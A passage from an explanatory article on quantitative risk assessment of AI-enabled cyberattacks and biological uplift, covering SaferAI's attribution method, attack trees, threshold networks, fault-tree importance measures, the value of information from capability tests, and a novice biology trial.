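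To find what drives the increases, SaferAI uses Shapley values, which divide a total among the factors that produce it. Since the total is a product, each factor's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers, leaves the number of attempts unchanged, and multiplies the chance of success by 1.5 and the damage by 1.2. The total rises to 3.6 times its original value. The shares are then 54% for the number of attackers, 32% for the chance of success, 14% for the damage and zero for the number of attempts.

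None of the four factors consistently ranked first across the nine scenarios. According to the paper's summary, AI helps most with running malicious code, causing the final damage and getting into the system. The detailed results add moving between machines and gaining higher privileges. AI's effect on even these five tactics varies a good deal between scenarios, and in some the chance of getting in fell.

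These shares measure how much AI has changed each number. An analyst can't use them to choose which tactic to test, because every tactic in the model is necessary, including those with a share of zero. An attacker who can't copy out the data fails to steal it, even if AI hasn't made copying easier.

### The attacker's choice of route

Murray and colleagues considered attack trees, the computer-security counterpart of fault trees, which Bruce Schneier described in 1999. The root of an attack tree is the attacker's goal, and the branches are ways to reach it. The team decided against attack trees because a detailed tree would describe one particular network, for which data are sparse, and would need more estimates than experts could supply.

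However, an attack tree makes it easier to see that the attacker chooses a route. An attacker who finds one route blocked will look for another, whereas a valve doesn't fail more often because an engineer has replaced the pump beside it.

Suppose an attacker can get into a company either by tricking an employee, with a 30% chance of success, or by exploiting a software flaw, with a 20% chance, and has time to try only one. The attacker chooses to trick an employee. If the company then trains its staff and cuts that chance to 10%, the attacker will switch to the software flaw. The risk therefore falls only to 20%, and more training won't lower it further. An analyst who assumed that the attacker wouldn't switch would expect the risk to fall to 10%.

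Records of past attacks have the same problem, because they show which routes attackers chose under past defences. A route may be rare in the records only because an easier one was available. If an analyst enters its past frequency as a fixed probability, the model will understate the risk once defenders close the easier route.

The SaferAI models also leave out how defenders would respond to AI, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt it faster. In their workshop report of September 2026, Jackson and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders adapt both during an attack and from month to month. Modelers could include these responses, but they would have to estimate more numbers for each one. They could instead keep the model simple and replace it often.

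### Thresholds in place of losses

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also propose Bayesian networks, but to decide when a risk has become intolerable. They object that AI companies' thresholds are mostly yes-or-no tests of capability, with vague qualifiers such as "meaningful". Their network would instead give the probability that a risk is low, medium, high or intolerable.

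Their sample threshold is roughly that AI changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can cope, so the network also includes variables for defences. In their phishing example, one variable is the increase in phishing caused by AI. It has four possible states, and its probabilities could depend on which AI tools are available and how well companies detect phishing. To inform another variable, they cite an experiment in which people clicked on 54% of the messages from an automated system. The rate was the same for human experts and 12% for traditional phishing.

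The workshop report, whose authors include members of both teams, says the two approaches suit different questions. A SaferAI model describes one attack in detail and can help a company choose which step to defend. A regulator could use a threshold network to decide when to order an audit or a pause in deployment.

Threshold networks can become very large. If a variable has four states and depends on five others with four states each, someone has to supply a set of probabilities for each of the 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations of those five variables' states. The network can't determine how much risk is too much, which Jackson and colleagues call a societal question. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators set the tolerable level beforehand and compare developers' results with it.

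According to Jackson and colleagues, a finished network could show which AI capability, if it advanced unexpectedly, would bring a threshold closest, and which defence would reduce the risk most. Reliability engineers have standard measures for both.

### Four importance measures

An importance measure ranks basic events by their effect on the probability of the top event. Take a threat that needs three independent prerequisites, so that T = A · B · C. They have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and T has a probability of 0.27. The four most common measures are:

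- *Birnbaum importance*: the probability of the top event if the basic event is present, minus its probability if the basic event is absent.
- *Fussell-Vesely importance*: the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the basic event occurs, divided by the probability of the top event.
- *Risk achievement worth*: the probability of the top event if the basic event is present, divided by its present probability.
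- *Risk reduction worth*: the present probability of the top event, divided by its probability if the basic event is absent.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being present | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Birnbaum importance | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk achievement worth | 1.11 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Risk reduction worth | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

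If C is present, T has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and if C is absent, T can't occur. C has the highest Birnbaum importance because A and B are both likely, so whether T occurs often depends on C. Fussell-Vesely importance and risk reduction worth are the same for all three because they all belong to the only cut set. The tactics in a SaferAI model would tie on both measures for the same reason.

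The risk achievement worth of a necessary prerequisite is 1 divided by its probability. Murray and colleagues in effect used this to save work by not asking the experts about any factor with a baseline probability of 85% or more, because raising that probability to 100% would multiply the risk by at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18.

The measures disagree more in a tree with several cut sets. *Identifying Maximum Probability Minimal Cut Sets with MaxSAT* (Barrère and Hankin, 2020) uses a fire protection system as an example. The system fails if both sensors fail (with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1), if there is no water (0.001), if the nozzles are blocked (0.002), or if the automatic trigger fails (0.05) while a broken connection (0.1) or a cyberattack (0.05) disables the remote control. The probability that the system fails is about 0.03. The most probable minimal cut set is the failure of both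 sensors, at 0.02.

Each sensor has a Fussell-Vesely importance of about 0.67, and the lack of water has 0.03. But the risk achievement worth of the lack of water is 33, compared with 3.6 and 6.9 for the sensors. An engineer who wants to lower today's risk should improve the sensors, but should also keep checking that there is water. A dangerous capability that today's models almost certainly lack may be like the lack of water. It contributes little to the present risk, but each new model is worth testing for it because the risk would jump if a model had it.

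### Finding one absence cheaply

None of these measures accounts for what a test costs or how likely it is to show that a prerequisite is absent. Suppose that testing A costs $0.1 million, testing B costs $0.2 million and testing C costs $1.0 million, and that the tests are never wrong. The analyst wants to rule out the threat as cheaply as possible. All three prerequisites are necessary, so the analyst can stop testing once one is found to be absent.

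The best order follows from comparing two neighbouring tests. Let the prerequisites i and j have probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ and test costs cᵢ and cⱼ. Testing i first costs cᵢ + pᵢ · cⱼ on average, because the second test is needed only if i is present. Testing j first costs cⱼ + pⱼ · cᵢ. Rearranging shows that i should go first if

(1 − pᵢ) / cᵢ > (1 − pⱼ) / cⱼ.

The analyst should therefore test in order of the probability of absence divided by the cost. The ratios are 0.1/0.1 = 1 for A, 0.4/0.2 = 2 for B and 0.5/1.0 = 0.5 for C, so the best order is B, A, C. Its expected cost is

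0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.80.

| Order | Expected cost of testing |
|---|---|
| B, A, C | 0.80 |
| A, B, C | 0.82 |
| B, C, A | 0.83 |
| A, C, B | 1.09 |
| C, B, A | 1.13 |
| C, A, B | 1.14 |

Ranking the prerequisites by Birnbaum importance would give the testing order C, B, A, which costs about 40% more than the best order. Most of the saving comes from testing B before C, and the position of A hardly matters. In 27% of cases all three prerequisites are present, and the analyst runs all three tests, at a total cost of 1.3, without ruling anything out.

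### What a finding is worth

Ruling out a threat is useful mainly for the decisions that depend on it. Suppose the threat would cause a loss of 10, and a safeguard that costs 2 would prevent the loss completely. Without any tests, the expected loss without the safeguard is 0.27 × 10 = 2.7. This is more than the safeguard costs, so it is better to buy it.

The value of information is the expected gain from being able to change a decision in light of a finding. If a test shows that B is absent (probability 0.4), the company can skip the safeguard and save 2. If B is present, the expected loss rises to 4.5 and the company buys the safeguard, as it would have without the test. Finding out whether B is present is therefore worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. By the same reasoning, a finding about A is worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and one about C is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1.0.

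Testing C would give the most valuable finding, but the test costs 1.0, which is exactly what the finding is worth. After subtracting the cost of the test, testing B is worth 0.6 and testing A is worth 0.1. The company should test B first and, if B is present, test A. If A is present too, testing C would again be worth exactly what it costs. This plan reduces the total expected cost, including the safeguard, from 2 to 1.34.

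The same findings have different values if the safeguard has a different price:

| Price of the safeguard | Best choice without tests | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Buy it | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Accept the risk | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 6 | Accept the risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The importance measures are the same in every row because they depend only on the tree and its probabilities. At a price of 6, no single finding has any value, because even if C is present, the expected loss is only 5.4 and the company would still accept the risk.

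Testing is still worthwhile at that price, even though no single test is worth its cost on its own. Suppose the company tests B, A and C in turn, stops at the first absence, and buys the safeguard only if all three are present. In those 27% of cases it pays 6 instead of losing 10, which is worth 0.27 × 4 = 1.08 on average. The tests cost 0.80, so the sequence has a net value of 0.28.

### Tests that can be wrong

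We now assume that each test has the error rates from the DeepMind example, with a 20% chance of missing a prerequisite that is present and no false alarms. The safeguard again costs 2.

The test of B now finds nothing with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. The company then skips the safeguard, which saves 0.52 × 2 = 1.04 on average. But the chance that the whole threat is real and the test misses B is 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.054, which adds an expected loss of 0.54. The test is therefore worth 1.04 − 0.54 = 0.50.

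| | Value of a perfect test | Value if it misses 20% | The same, less the cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.66 | −0.34 |

B is still the best prerequisite to test first, and its test is now the only single test worth its cost. The test of A loses the largest share of its value because A is present in 90% of cases, so most results that seem to show its absence are misses. A test of B would become worthless if it missed more than about 53% of the time, because the company would then buy the safeguard whatever the result.

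### A second route

Now suppose the tests are perfect again, but a fourth prerequisite, D, can take the place of C. It also has a probability of 0.5 and is independent of the others. The tree becomes

T = A · B · (C + D),

and T has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.405.

A finding about C was worth 1.0 but is now worth nothing by itself. Even if C is absent, the route through D leaves an expected loss of 2.7, so the company still buys the safeguard. Findings about A and B are still worth 0.2 and 0.8, because both routes require A and B. An analyst who suspects that a tree is missing some routes therefore has a reason to test first the prerequisites that any missing route would probably share.

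An OR gate also reverses the rule for test order. An analyst checking whether C or D is present can stop as soon as one is found, so the first test should be the one with the highest ratio of probability of presence to cost. In a tree with both kinds of gate, the two rules can conflict, and the analyst may have to compare the expected costs of whole testing plans.

### A biology trial and its shelf life

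The most informative tests are often slow. For an AI model to help a novice make a biological weapon, a much-discussed threat, it must make novices substantially better at laboratory work. Models do well on written biology tests, but these don't measure hands-on skill or how novices use a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people, which it describes as the largest public one of its kind. The researchers registered their plan in advance and had the outcomes judged independently.

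On the main endpoint, 5.2% of the people with access to a language model succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without. These percentages are consistent with four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The trial found no sign that the models helped on this endpoint, but with so few successes it could easily have missed a real effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with a model to 6 points better, and a 6-point gain would nearly double the success rate. If the models had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have detected the effect less than a third of the time.

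The participants used models from mid-2025, and the results came out in February 2026. The earlier test of B, with the original tree and a safeguard that costs 2, shows how such a delay can reduce a test's value. Suppose a perfect test finds that B is absent, but a newer model has replaced the tested one by the time the result comes out. If the newer model has a chance r of having acquired B, skipping the safeguard brings an expected loss of 4.5r. The finding is then worth 0.4 × (2 − 4.5r), as long as that is above zero.

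| Chance that the newer model has acquired B | Value of the finding | Less the cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 40% | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.20 |

Nobody knows the right value of r for the biology trial. In hacking, at least, a few months have made a large difference. Murray and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 55% by October.

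A benchmark takes much less time to run than a trial with people, and SaferAI's method can estimate the risk from AI models that don't exist yet. But the method relies on expert judgement about what the scores mean. The workshop report suggests using trials to check parts of such a risk model, by comparing the measured effect with the model's estimate before adding the new data to it. Most participants also thought analysts should update a risk model when the evidence changes, for example after the release of a much more capable AI, and not only on fixed dates.

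Some results from a slow trial stay valid longer than others. The success rate of people without a language model depends on how hard the work is and how skilled novices are, and neither changes much when a company releases a new model. A finding that a prerequisite is present also tends to stay valid, since new models seldom lose an ability unless the developer removes it. When the safeguard cost 6, the tests were valuable because they could show that all three prerequisites were present, and a newer model would probably still have them. When it cost 2, the tests were valuable because they could show that a prerequisite was missing, but the next model might have it.
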